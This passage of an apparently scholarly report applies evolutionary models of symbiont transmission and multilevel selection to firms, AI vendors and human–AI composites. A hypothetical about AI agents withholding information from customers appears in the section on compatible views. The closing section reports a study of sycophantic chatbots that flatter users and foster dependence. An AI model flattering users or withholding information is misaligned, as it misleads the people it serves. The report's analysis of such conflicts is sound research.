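A defender of composites can answer the view that AI systems are the evolving population by pointing out that a copy of an AI system usually keeps running because some person or firm pays for the computing. Which copies multiply therefore depends partly on who uses them. This reply works well for a configuration that belongs to one user but poorly for a model with a million users, whose success depends on the average across all of them. It would fail altogether if AI systems obtained computing power for themselves. Even then, AI lineages that reproduced on their own could later join with human ones, which is one of Rainey's routes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) similarly questions whether present trends, such as larger systems and teams of agents, amount to a major transition, because ordinary evolution produces such changes too. But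 it says that a human–machine symbiosis that created a new kind of individual definitely would be one.

Even if people breed AI systems as they breed animals, selection on composites that include those systems can be blind. Under Rainey's imagined rule, a law controls the copying of every family's device, so the devices are fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. But nobody chooses which families have more children, so selection among the pairs of people and devices is blind. The same can happen with firms. A manager chooses an AI system with foresight, but no manager decides which of a hundred firms will still exist in ten years. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can lead to results that none of the competitors intended. They could answer that customers and regulators also have foresight, as the Pan Am case suggests. But customers mostly judge prices and delays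 and seldom know how a firm combines its staff with its software, so a way of combining them could spread through an industry without anyone having selected it on purpose.

A defender of human–AI systems as units of selection can answer the view that AI is only technology or part of the environment by pointing out that a freight company can copy its AI configuration into a new company, whereas a mill opening a second site has to leave its river behind. The defender should concede that a firm's need for a model doesn't prove that the two form a unit of selection, but Rainey's test is whether a composite descends from an earlier composite, which doesn't depend on need. Most firms today would fail that test, and the technology view is probably correct for them. The defender has no comparable reply for whole societies unless growth or persistence counts as reproduction.

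### Where the views are compatible

Selection can act on AI agents and on firms at the same time, as it does on the particles and the moulds in Lewontin's example. Two freight companies, A and B, might each run 100 AI agents, some of which write long messages that keep staff coming back with questions. These chatty agents make up 20 of the 100 in A and 80 of the 100 in B. Managers renew the agents that staff use most, so after a year the chatty share has risen to 25 per cent in A and 84 per cent in B. But chatty agents waste time, so A wins customers and expands to 200 agents, while B shrinks to 50. The chatty share has risen within both companies but fallen overall, from half of all agents to 37 per cent (92 of 250).

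Each rival view correctly describes part of this example. The agents form a population, the managers breed them, and the market favours one firm over the other. No composite in the example is a reproducer yet, because firm A has grown without founding another company.

The views conflict when they explain the same trait. Suppose in ten years many businesses' AI agents withhold information from customers. Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues might say that withholding helped the agents to spread. Boudry and Friederich might say that managers wanted it. A defender of composites might say that firms whose staff and agents jointly withheld information founded more new firms than their rivals did. Researchers could begin to tell these explanations apart with records of which agents managers renewed, what the managers had asked for, and which firms went on to found others.

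## How faithfully the partners are passed on together

Selection may favour hosts with a helpful symbiont, or firms with a well-configured AI system, but change very little if the next generation doesn't end up with the favoured partner. The next generation can inherit the partner or acquire it elsewhere, so the outcome depends on how often it inherits the partner and which partners it would otherwise acquire.

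### A model of transmission

Suppose a share *p* of hosts carry a helpful symbiont, and these hosts leave 1 + *s* young for every one that other hosts leave. Among the young, the share whose parent carried the symbiont is:

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *sp*)

This is a case of the standard equation for selection, which multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness and divides by the population's average fitness. *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2026) also applies this equation to holobionts.

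Each young host then inherits its parent's type, with or without the symbiont, with probability *v*, the transmission fidelity. Otherwise it draws from a pool, such as the surrounding seawater, which supplies the symbiont with probability *q*. The share of the new generation that carries the symbiont is:

*vp*′ + (1 − *v*)*q*

If half the hosts carry the symbiont and it raises their fitness by 10 per cent, *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.1 and *p*′ is 0.5238. How much of that increase lasts depends on *v* and *q*:

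| Transmission fidelity | Pool | Gain in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | not used | 0.0238 |
| *v* = 0.1 | *q* = *p*, the share before selection | 0.0024 |
| *v* = 0.1 | *q* = *p*′, the share after selection | 0.0238 |

In the middle row, nine in ten of the young draw from a pool that selection has not affected, so the population loses nine tenths of the gain. The symbiont then takes about 235 generations to spread from half the hosts to nine tenths, compared with 23 under perfect inheritance. In the bottom row, again only one in ten of the young inherit their symbionts, but successful hosts have released theirs into the pool, so young that draw from it do as well on average as young that inherit.

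Many real pools probably fall between the cases in the last two rows. If the current hosts supply a fraction *r* of the pool and the rest is unchanged, the population keeps *v* + (1 − *v*)*r* of the gain. With *v* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, it keeps 55 per cent.

A pool that never changes holds selection back even more. If *q* stays at 0.5, the symbiont stops spreading at 50.3 per cent of hosts when *v* is 0.1, and at 68 per cent even when *v* is 0.9. The young that draw from the pool keep pulling the share back towards a half.

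### Successful hosts can restock the pool

In *Holobiont Evolution*, Roughgarden (2020) argues that selection can work without vertical transmission, for the reason in the bottom row of the table. Defenders of the holobiont usually answer their critics by arguing that vertical transmission is more common than it seems. Roughgarden finds that answer unsatisfying because most corals, for example, take their algae from open water.

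The paper compares two computer models. In the vertical model, young hosts start with as many microbes as their parent had, except that each microbe has a small chance of leaving for a common pool, which all hosts then share equally. The more microbes leave, the weaker the effect of selection. If all of them left, every host would get the same number back, and selection would have no differences to act on.

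In the horizontal model, all the microbes leave their hosts and enter a pool, from which young hosts pick up many or few by chance. Hosts with many helpful microbes have more young and also release more microbes. The pool then holds more microbes per young host, so the next generation starts with more. The opposite happens with parasites, because the hosts that reproduce most have few to release. In both models, helpful microbes became more common and parasites rarer, unless the parasites multiplied inside their hosts faster than selection could reduce them.

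A later paper with the same main title, *Holobiont Evolution* (Roughgarden 2022), gives a formula for the drawing step. The chance that a young host picks up at least one microbe is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ is the number of microbes in the pool per young host times *d*, a factor for how easily microbes reach a host and settle in it. If *d* is 1 and there is one microbe per young host, 63 per cent of the young acquire the microbe. If successful hosts double the supply, 86 per cent do. If *d* is only 0.1, because the water dilutes the microbes or the hosts reject most of them, the same doubling raises the figure from 10 to 18 per cent.

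Roughgarden calls this process *collective inheritance*, in contrast to the *lineal inheritance* of vertical transmission. The pool of microbes has the same role as the pool of eggs and sperm has for the host's own genes. On this view, Lewontin's condition of heredity is too narrow, because the young must resemble the parents that selection favoured, but not necessarily their own parents.

The models seem sound, but they rely on generous assumptions. In the 2022 model, microbes that find no host die, so the whole pool comes from the current hosts and *r* is 1. Lloyd and Wade point out that only a tiny fraction of *Vibrio fischeri* lives in squid at any time, which suggests that *r* is much lower in that case. If squid supplied 1 per cent of the bacteria in the water and no young squid inherited any, the population would keep only 1 per cent of the gain from selection.

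The 2022 model also assumes that hosts with more young release more microbes. That may be true where a helpful microbe keeps its host alive longer, since the host then has more time to release microbes. But if the microbe only helps the host lay more eggs, the host may not release any more microbes.

Particular pairings break up when young take their partners from a shared pool, even a fully restocked one. Suppose alga A suits half of a reef's corals, alga B suits the other half, and the two algae are equally common. Well-matched corals leave more young, but both algae do equally well, so restocking leaves the pool's mixture unchanged. As in Lloyd and Wade's account, only the young that inherit their parent's alga preserve any of the excess of good matches.

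Restocking can therefore make a good microbe common among hosts without any host–microbe combination forming a lineage. The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis project, which generally defends the holobiont as a unit of selection, accepts that a holobiont with horizontally acquired microbes is not a reproducer. The 2022 paper predicts that the close fit between hosts and microbes comes from hosts screening out unhelpful microbes and the remaining microbes then competing, rather than from selection on holobionts.

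### Hurst's argument about microbial heredity

Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, distinguishes two reasons why young hosts might have microbes like their parents'. In *direct heredity*, the offspring's microbes descend from the parents' microbes. In *indirect heredity*, the offspring inherit host genes that favour certain microbes, then pick up those microbes from their surroundings. Devanesan's argument about the immune system relies on indirect heredity.

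With direct heredity, a microbe's success depends on its host's reproduction. A strain of *Buchnera* has descendants only if its aphid does, so a strain that helps aphids reproduce becomes more common. Young squid get *Vibrio fischeri* from the water, so the bacteria gain nothing when their own squid reproduces. They do benefit from its survival, because a squid expels about 90 per cent of its bacteria every day and these can colonise other squid. The longer the squid lives, the more chances its bacteria have to spread.

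In the human gut, even the link between a microbe's success and its host's survival is weak. Strains come and go, and a strain that will soon disappear gains little from its host living longer. Its success depends mostly on how well it competes with other microbes, survives viruses and the immune system, and leaves the body in faeces. Hurst concludes that the fitness of the whole holobiont has very little influence on how such microbes evolve.

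Hurst argues that directly inherited symbionts can be modelled almost like genes. One difference is that inheritance often fails. In many insects, 95 to 99 per cent of a mother's young receive her symbiont. If the remaining young have no pool to draw from, *q* is zero, and a rare symbiont spreads only if *v*(1 + *s*) is greater than 1. It must therefore raise its host's fitness by just over 1 per cent when *v* is 0.99, and by more than 5 per cent when *v* is 0.95.

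The same equation gives the share of hosts that eventually carry the symbiont. A symbiont that raises fitness by 10 per cent settles at 89 per cent of hosts when *v* is 0.99, but at 45 per cent when *v* is 0.95. A small loss in each generation can therefore keep a useful symbiont out of half the population. About 40 per cent of wild *Drosophila hydei* fruit flies carry *Spiroplasma*, a bacterium that protects them from some parasitic wasps. Imperfect inheritance may partly explain why more flies don't carry it, although the benefit also varies with the number of wasps.

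Inherited symbionts can spread quickly when they bring a large advantage. For example, a strain of *Rickettsia* spread through whiteflies in the United States within ten years. Hurst argues that direct heredity is common, since over half of insect species carry inherited bacteria, but that it mostly involves one or a few microbes at a time.

High fidelity also lets harmful mutations build up. Symbionts that pass only from mother to young rarely exchange genes with other strains, so selection can't easily remove the mutations. *Buchnera*'s proteins have become very sensitive to heat, which may limit where aphids can live. An aphid cannot replace its *Buchnera* with a hardier microbe from outside, whereas corals can take in new algae.

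Hurst discusses an objection from the biologist Fitzpatrick, who argues that what matters is *covariance*, the tendency of certain host genes and microbes to occur together. Vertical transmission produces covariance, but geography can too. If hosts and microbes both stay close to where they were born, a young host will often meet descendants of its parents' microbes without inheriting any directly. In the model, the pool is then local, and each family partly restocks its own. Hurst accepts this but expects the association to weaken wherever microbes replace one another within a host, as they do in large gut communities.

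### Measured transmission in mice and sponges

The value of *v* is close to 1 for *Buchnera*, which aphids pass on inside cells that fuse with the developing embryo. It is harder to measure for whole communities of microbes, and the results vary.

In *Transmission modes of the mammalian gut microbiota* (2018), Moeller and colleagues bred 17 inbred lines from two wild populations of mice and followed their gut bacteria for up to 11 generations. Each line kept its own distinct community, which implies that young mice got most of their bacteria from their parents. The kinds of bacteria that did cross between lines tended to be relatives of bacteria that cause disease in people.

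The mice, however, lived in cages, which left the young with few sources of bacteria other than their families. Williams notes in the news report *Mouse Microbiomes Are Mostly Inherited* that bacteria could move between cages only through the air or on the people who handled the animals. The experiment therefore shows that mice can pass on a community for 11 generations when few outside bacteria can reach them, but not that wild mice do.

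Wanelik, Raulo and colleagues (2023), in *Maternal transmission gives way to social transmission during gut microbiota assembly*, compared the bacteria that wild wood mice shared with their mothers to those they shared with the animals they associated with. Both influences were detectable early in life, but as the mice grew older, the mother's influence faded and that of companions increased. For selection, the relevant value of *v* compares a parent with its offspring once the offspring are old enough to breed, so a study of newborn mice would overestimate it.

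Host genes may also account for part of the resemblance within families. *The host genotype actively shapes its microbiome across generations in laboratory mice*, published in 2024, found that the host's genes influenced its microbes most, followed by its maternal line. It also notes that a father who stays in the cage while the pups grow up can pass on his bacteria. Keeping the host's genes the same and changing only the foster mother would help separate Hurst's two kinds of heredity.

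*Vertical transmission of sponge microbiota is inconsistent and unfaithful* (Björk and colleagues, 2019) probably offers the most informative comparison. It compares the microbes of larvae, their parents and neighbouring adults in eight sponge species. To know which larva came from which parent, Björk spent a summer on the Spanish coast fitting traps around individual adult sponges and catching the larvae as they left.

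Larvae shared 44.8 per cent of their microbes with their own parents and 44.5 per cent with other adults of the same species, so the overlap with parents is not in itself evidence of substantial inheritance. Among microbes that did not also live in the seawater, the figures were 11.3 per cent for parents and 8.8 per cent for other adults, a real but small difference. Siblings had only 17 per cent of their apparently inherited microbes in common.

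The larvae may well have received many microbes from their parents. If all the adults on a reef carry much the same microbes, a larva that inherits them looks the same as one that gets them from a neighbour. But selection requires differences between families, and these sponges showed very few. Without the comparison with neighbours, 44.8 per cent could easily have been mistaken for an estimate of *v*.

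Sponges can also have characteristic communities of microbes without inheriting any. *On the way to specificity* reports on two species whose larvae contain no microbes but whose adults have species-specific communities. In sponges that do inherit microbes, the community changes once the young sponge begins to pump water through its body. The review *Symbiont transmission in marine sponges* (2022) describes inheritance in sponges as "leaky" and adds that parents pass on some microbes that they recently took from the sea.

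### Measured transmission in people and bees

In people, researchers can trace individual microbial strains, which distinguish families better than species do. The 2024 review *The role of animal hosts in shaping gut microbiome variation* reports that about half of an infant's gut community consists of strains identical to its mother's. Babies born vaginally start with communities that resemble their mother's vaginal microbes, while those born by Caesarean section start with communities that resemble skin microbes.

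It is less clear how many inherited strains last from infancy to parenthood. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg (2021), in *Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations*, cite inherited strains that lasted at least a year after birth. Hurst cites a study of adults over five years in which 36 per cent of strains were found at more than one time point. If half of a mother's strains reach her child and half of those last until the child becomes a parent, *v* over a full generation is 0.25. A grandchild would then have about 6 per cent of its grandmother's strains by the time it had children.

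Researchers also disagree about how much host genes contribute. Hurst cites evidence that identical twins have more similar gut communities than fraternal twins, which suggests indirect heredity. Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg cite evidence that gut communities are about equally similar in adult identical and fraternal twins, and infer that physical contact matters more than genes. They also report that 97 per cent of the microbial traits examined in wild baboons were significantly heritable. That figure is the share of traits with some detectable inherited influence, and it does not measure how strong the influence is.

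Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg think critics underestimate transmission for three reasons. Tests can miss rare microbes that a parent has passed on. Horizontal transmission can also be very accurate, as when every young squid finds the right bacterium. And the young may inherit functions even when the microbial species differ. The point about rare microbes is a fair criticism of the methods. The squid example faces the same objection here as in Devanesan's argument, because it creates no differences between families. The claim about functions would help their case if families differed in function. But according to the review of symbiont transmission, nobody has yet tested, in sponges at least, whether functions remain stable between generations.

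Whether transmission is vertical can also depend on what is treated as the host. In the experiments Roughgarden cites, newborn honeybees without microbes acquired a normal gut community from the hive and their nestmates. For the individual bee, this is horizontal transmission. But the nestmates are its relatives, and if new colonies start with bees from an old one, the old colony passes its microbes on to them. A microbe could then have a low *v* among bees and a high *v* among colonies.

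A new employee who learns to use the company's AI system is in much the same position as the newborn bee. One company could pass the system on to another, even though employees do not inherit it from their parents.

### Copying, switching and losing AI

The works discussed here contain no measurements of *v* for AI systems, so applying the transmission model to them is this report's own reasoning. When a freight company founds another, it can copy its AI configuration to the new company, but the new company usually has to rent the vendor's AI model, as its competitors do. In the transmission model, the new company inherits the configuration and draws the vendor's AI model from a pool.

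A new company may start with an exact copy of its parent's instructions, as a newborn may start with its mother's microbes, but that doesn't guarantee a high *v*. The company may later replace the instructions with a standard set that the whole industry uses, which would reduce *v* because the company would come to resemble its competitors as much as its parent. If it instead writes better instructions of its own, the change is more like a mutation, and any company it founds later can inherit it.

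A company that switches vendors can easily move its written instructions and records to another model. Fine-tuning changes the internal settings of one model, so the company would have to repeat it on the new one, using examples it had kept. The same instructions may also have different effects on the new model. Told to "give regular customers a fair discount", one model might offer 5 per cent and another 12.

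Companies do not always choose when to switch models. When a vendor retires a model, every customer has to move, including those whose configurations worked best with it. A vendor can also cut off a single customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool. The proposed date is 12 November, so the effect on Cursor is not yet known. Cursor would presumably keep the instructions and records it has built up around those models, but would have to use them with other models. The change of owner prompted the decision, and a partnership can end this way even if it is working well.

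Stencel and Wloch-Salamon describe a model by van Vliet and Doebeli in which selection can act on holobionts only if vertical transmission outweighs horizontal transmission and the inherited microbial community changes slowly relative to the host's generation time. Short-lived insects might meet these conditions, but long-lived mammals probably don't, because their microbes have years in which to change.

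A firm is more like the mammal. Suppose it founds a new company every ten years, its vendor replaces the model every year, and each replacement leaves 90 per cent of the firm's working instructions unaffected. After ten replacements, about 35 per cent would still work as they did originally. A sales team that splits every year would go through only one replacement per generation, so 90 per cent would still work. In this respect, teams are better candidates for units of selection than firms, although it is harder to tell which team descended from which.

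Researchers could estimate *v* for firms with the comparison that Björk and colleagues used for sponges. They might give 1,000 past orders to the AI systems of a parent company, its offspring and an unrelated competitor. Suppose the parent and offspring quoted the same price for 920 orders, and the offspring and competitor did so for 915. Nearly all the resemblance between parent and offspring would then come from something the whole industry shares, most likely the vendor's model, even though the 920 matches alone would look like very strong inheritance.

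### When every rival uses the same model

The gain from one round of selection, before transmission, can also be written as:

*p*′ − *p* = *sp*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *sp*)

The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the population varies in its use of a given AI model. It is greatest when half the firms use the model and zero when all of them do (*p* = 1). If every freight company rents the same model, selection among the companies cannot favour or disfavour that model, however much it improves their business. Selection can still act on differences in how the companies configure the model, as it can among families whose inherited devices all run one model.

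Selection also changes little when nearly all firms use the same model. A model with a 10 per cent advantage gains 2.4 percentage points in one round of selection if half the firms already use it, but only 0.4 if 95 per cent do.

The vendor can change what is in the pool by training on its customers' data. Suppose one company's staff and AI system work out a better way to combine half-empty loads. If the vendor never trains on customer data, the method stays in that company's configuration, and only the company's offspring inherit it. If the vendor trains on data from all its customers, and the successful ones supply more data because they use the system more, the next version of the model will reflect their methods more strongly. Successful users then contribute more to the pool, as successful hosts do in Roughgarden's models.

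Unlike seawater, a vendor can pick out the best method and give it to every company in a single update, so *q* in the model would be 1 instead of *p*′. Competition among companies might have taken decades to spread the method as widely. But the company that invented it would lose its advantage, and selection would have no differences left to act on. A contract that bars the vendor from training on a customer's data would slow the spread of good methods and preserve differences between companies.

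Restocking can also happen without retraining. New companies, whoever founded them, often buy the models that successful companies use. A good model then spreads through an industry even if no firm passes anything on to an offspring firm. This is selection among models, with firms as their environment.

### What people pass on after the AI has gone

An AI system may also change people in ways that last after they stop using it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which machines were present only in the first of five generations. Its 1,155 human participants earned points by choosing ten moves through a network. Most people avoid early losses, but the highest score required accepting them to reach later moves worth 400 points each.

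The experimenters set up 30 populations. Fifteen had eight people in every generation. The other fifteen began with five people and three machine players, followed by four generations of eight people. The people in the first generation got through six networks in five minutes of practice, while the machines got through 1,000 in the same time. Everyone in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and then recorded moves for the next generation to watch. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

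In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the fifteen mixed populations, which included both people and machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. People in nine of these populations still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, while people in the other six learned it and then lost it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations could also describe the strategy in words, so many of them were doing more than copying moves.

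The learners looked at several players and chose a successful one, rather than inheriting from a fixed parent. This is much like drawing from a pool that the best performers have restocked. Roughgarden suggested in 2020 that collective inheritance might help explain culture, in which the young draw on the pooled knowledge of their parents' generation. A computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues supports the comparison. When simulated learners picked someone at random instead of the best performer, adding machines no longer helped a hard-to-discover strategy take hold.

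The experiment is good evidence that people can preserve a strategy an AI system discovered, but not that people and AI form lines of descent together. The machines had no offspring, and the populations didn't compete or found new populations. By the last generation, only people had the strategy, and they could use it without any machine.

Some discoveries are too complicated for people to adopt in this way. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins but has not yet given biologists a new intuition for doing so themselves. To pass on that ability, a research group would also have to pass on access to the system.

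## Conflicts of interest between the partners

A host can faithfully inherit a partner that harms it. Partners are in conflict over a trait when it causes one of them to be copied more but harms the whole. For example, a gut bacterium that makes a vitamin for its host uses energy it could have used to divide. A mutant that stops making the vitamin leaves more descendants inside that host, but the host has fewer offspring. A trait that harms the host without helping the partner multiply does not create a conflict in this sense. If a bacterium leaks a toxin that doesn't help it grow, selection among the bacteria does not favour the leak, however ill the host becomes.

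### Selection among hosts and change within them

Biologists often separate the two levels with an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*W*, *z*)/*W̄* + E(*W*Δ*z*)/*W̄*

Here *z* is a trait of each host, such as the share of its bacteria that make the vitamin. *W* is the number of young the host leaves, and *W̄* is the average of *W* over all hosts. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *z*), measures selection among hosts, and is positive if hosts with more vitamin-makers leave more young. Δ*z* is the difference between a host's own *z* and the average *z* of its young. E(*W*Δ*z*) multiplies that difference by the number of young each host leaves, then averages the result over all hosts. It measures what happens inside hosts and during transmission, including any takeover by bacteria that make no vitamin.

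Suppose half the hosts carry only vitamin-makers and half carry none, and the vitamin raises a host's fitness by 10 per cent. The average fitness is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025, so selection among hosts raises the mean of *z* by 0.0238. Suppose also that, by the time a host reproduces, other bacteria have replaced a fraction *d* of its vitamin-makers. That lowers the mean by 0.5238 × *d*. The two effects cancel when *d* is about 4.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the vitamin-makers still increase from 50 to 51.3 per cent of all the bacteria. At 10 per cent, they fall to 47.1 per cent and keep falling in later generations, although every host would be better off with them.

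Making the vitamin can push *d* past that limit even if it slows the bacteria's growth only very slightly, because bacteria divide many times during one host's life. Suppose vitamin-makers start as 99 per cent of a host's bacteria and the others multiply 1 per cent faster at each division. The vitamin-makers still make up 97 per cent after 100 divisions, but only 41 per cent after 500. *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (Foster, Schluter and colleagues, 2017) reports an even faster change in a simulation of bacteria growing on a host's gut lining, where a strain that grew 1 per cent faster displaced its rival within days.

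Foster and colleagues conclude that most gut microbes evolve to compete with one another, and that their benefits to the host are largely by-products. Butyrate, which feeds the cells of the colon, is a waste product that bacteria also make outside any host. Making a by-product puts the bacterium at no added disadvantage, so *d* can be zero. If a strain makes a vitamin for its own growth and a famine kills the hosts that lack the vitamin, the strain will spread without conflict. They think such cases are probably rare, since the strains would have to differ a lot in how much they help the host but hardly at all in how well they compete.

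### Conflict between partners that are inherited together

Conflict can persist under vertical transmission. An inherited symbiont needs its host to have young, but many inherited symbionts pass only from mothers and cannot be transmitted through sons. The best-known case is *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of insects and their relatives. According to *The phage gene wmk is a candidate for male killing*, it infects an estimated 40 to 52 per cent of all arthropod species, and some strains kill the sons of infected mothers. The daughters may then face less competition for food and less inbreeding, and in some species they eat their dead brothers.

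Suppose an infected mother can find enough food for four young, and two daughters and two sons survive if the bacterium kills none of them. If it kills the sons as embryos, the extra food might keep a third daughter alive. The bacterium then has three hosts that can pass it on instead of two, but the mother has three surviving young instead of four.

Most of a mother's genes pass through sons as well as daughters, so if a bacterium kills her sons, selection favours any of these genes that stop it. *Intergenomic Arms Races* (Majerus and Majerus, 2010) reports such a gene, which rescues males, in a ladybird with a male-killing bacterium.

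Mitochondria are also inherited mainly from mothers, and they can still conflict with the rest of the cell after more than a billion years of living inside it. In some plants whose flowers are both male and female, mitochondria make the pollen sterile, so the plant reproduces only as a female. *Intragenomic conflict in populations infected by Parthenogenesis Inducing Wolbachia* describes how nuclear genes counteract this effect and restore the pollen's fertility.

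The same symbiont can both help and harm its host. Moran and Sloan point out that the inherited bacteria *Wolbachia* and *Spiroplasma* protect some insects from natural enemies while skewing their broods towards daughters. They take this as a reason not to call the hologenome the primary unit of selection, even where inheritance is strict.

Haag replies that ordinary individuals have conflicts of the same kind. According to one hypothesis, most sexual species have only two mating types because genes in the nucleus evolved to make mitochondria pass from one parent only, which stops two unrelated sets of mitochondria from competing inside the same cell. Like Haag's comparison with transposable elements, this is a fair reply to anyone who says an individual must have no internal conflicts. However, plants and animals have evolved ways of keeping their internal conflicts small, and a defender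 of holobionts has to show that a given host and its microbes also have ways of limiting theirs.

The inherited AI device in Rainey's thought experiment could create the same conflict of interest as *Wolbachia*. He suggested that copying data from only one parent would avoid conflict between two sets of data. But if that parent were always the mother, a configuration that led parents to give more resources to daughters than to sons would be copied into more devices, even if the family had fewer descendants overall. Choosing the parent at random would remove that bias.

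### How hosts control microbes they do not pass on

Young squid take their glowing bacteria from the sea, so inheritance does not align the two partners' interests. Yet mutant bacteria that make no light do not take over, even though making light uses energy. *Impact and Influence of the Natural Vibrio-Squid Symbiosis in Understanding Bacterial–Animal Interactions* describes an experiment in which such mutants colonised young squid as well as normal bacteria did for the first 24 hours. By 48 hours, squid with only the mutants held a quarter to a third as many bacteria as squid with only normal ones. The mutants also declined in squid that held both kinds, so the light from the normal bacteria did not sustain them.

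It is not certain how the squid displaces bacteria that stop making light. Foster and colleagues mention a hypothesis that squid enzymes produce a poison from substances that build up when the bacteria make no light. *Nocturnal Acidification*, a later review, states that the experiment did not establish the cause and that the mutants were not dying faster than normal bacteria, which does not fit easily with a poison.

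Legumes, which house bacteria in root nodules, similarly cut off a nodule's nutrients if its bacteria stop supplying nitrogen. Foster and colleagues think the host usually has control because there is one host and many microbes. A single strain among hundreds can rarely change the host's fate, and its rivals share any benefit, whereas a host that improves its whole community keeps the benefit. A symbiont that has the host to itself can control the host instead. For example, one fungus makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite down, then kills it and releases spores from its body.

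Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, tested this reasoning with a model in which hosts and symbionts can each evolve to invest in the other. When ten equally common strains compete in one host, a strain that helps the host uses its own resources to do so, while nine tenths of the benefit goes to strains that contribute nothing. Mutual benefit sustained cooperation only where the microbes in a host were closely related, the benefits were large and the microbes went through few generations in each host's lifetime. Cooperation collapsed in the model for a system like the human gut, because gut bacteria divide within hours while a human generation lasts about thirty years.

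When the model allowed hosts to favour the more helpful symbionts, cooperation returned. Having many microbial generations, which had previously ruined cooperation, now strengthened it because the host's preference acted on every generation. Sharp and Foster found two ways for host control to fail. If no unhelpful microbes ever arrive from outside, hosts have nothing to select against, so they stop putting resources into control and cooperation then decays. Control also fails if symbionts can keep the trait that the host monitors while no longer providing the help that accompanied it.

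Bacterial genomes offer some support. Animal immune systems react to flagella, the whip-like structures that bacteria swim with, and bacteria that live in animals tend to have lost their flagella but kept the ability to make butyrate. Swimming helps bacteria stay in a gut, so disuse alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

Selection on hosts can favour control, and selection on microbes can then favour whatever the host rewards, so none of this requires selection on holobionts. But control also makes selection on the combination more feasible, because it keeps *d* low.

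### When selection among hosts can prevail

Selection among hosts might also favour a helpful microbe that the host does not control, if that selection is strong enough to outweigh the microbe's losses inside each host. In *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution*, van Vliet and Doebeli (2019) found in a mathematical model that a trait that helps the host and puts the microbe at a disadvantage there can spread, but only under stringent conditions.

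In the model, a host resembles its parent less and less as it ages. It may start life with its parent's mixture of microbes, but microbes arriving from outside and competition among those inside gradually erase the resemblance. Selection among hosts requires some resemblance to remain when the host reproduces, so in the model it works best when hosts are short-lived and inherit most of their microbes.

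Roughgarden reached a more hopeful conclusion using models in which microbes return to a common pool, as *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations buffer the loss* notes in comparing the two approaches. The two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other. A common pool can spread a microbe that helps its host and multiplies well, but it does much less to spread one that is outcompeted inside every host, because that microbe also has fewer descendants to release.

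Sorting microbes into helpers and non-helpers is a simplification. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* (de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen, 2026) simulated groups drawn from 1,000 types, each of which affected the others differently. When the population was divided into groups that could split and replace one another, pairs of types that could coexist became rarer, and pairs in which either type could drive out the other if it was already common became more frequent. Selection among groups thus changed the community without simply making its members more cooperative.

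### Sixty communities of red and green bacteria

Rainey reports an experiment that shows both parts of the Price equation at work. The experimenters filled 60 small wells with two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each sample into a fresh well, so every surviving community had two offspring. They repeated this for 35 cycles.

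In one version they chose the 30 communities at random. Green cells grew slightly faster, and by the end every community was green. In the other version they chose the communities closest to yellow, and yellow communities persisted. The communities varied partly because of sampling. A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well typically contains about 5 too many or too few of one colour. Some of these errors offset the green cells' advantage, and choosing the yellowest communities preserved those errors.

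The experiment is good evidence that selection on wholes can hold back a part that would otherwise take over. It is convincing because the communities in the random version had the same wells, sampling and number of offspring. But the experimenters imposed the inheritance by keeping the communities apart, deciding which would reproduce and transferring the cells. Red and green cells had no evolved way of producing a yellow offspring, and at first most offspring communities did not closely resemble their parent.

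Rainey expects that continued selection would change this. If only one in ten offspring matched its yellow parent, a red mutant whose interactions with green cells raised this to one in two would give its community a great advantage. In a theoretical model he cites, such interactions evolved and corrected the sampling errors, and communities kept resembling their parents after the outside help stopped. The experiment with living bacteria did not show that step. For people and AI, it therefore supports only the claim that someone who copies successful combinations and shuts down the others can overcome a conflict within them, at least for as long as that person keeps doing it.

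### Flattery, reliance and what gets copied

The definition of conflict in these biological works also applies to AI models, though none of the works deals with misbehaving software. An AI model that misquotes one freight price in a thousand costs the company using it money. This is an evolutionary conflict if the errors also make the model more likely to be kept, copied or imitated. If they have no effect on which models the vendor keeps or which configurations the company renews, the fault may be serious, but it is not an evolutionary conflict.

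Flattery is the best-studied candidate for a conflict of interest between people and AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

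For a conflict to exist, the trait must harm the user and also be copied more often. The experiments show some harm to the user's dealings with other people. They also show that the trait increases the user's stated wish to return, but they did not follow what any vendor did with such preferences, so they do not show whether the trait is copied more often as a result.

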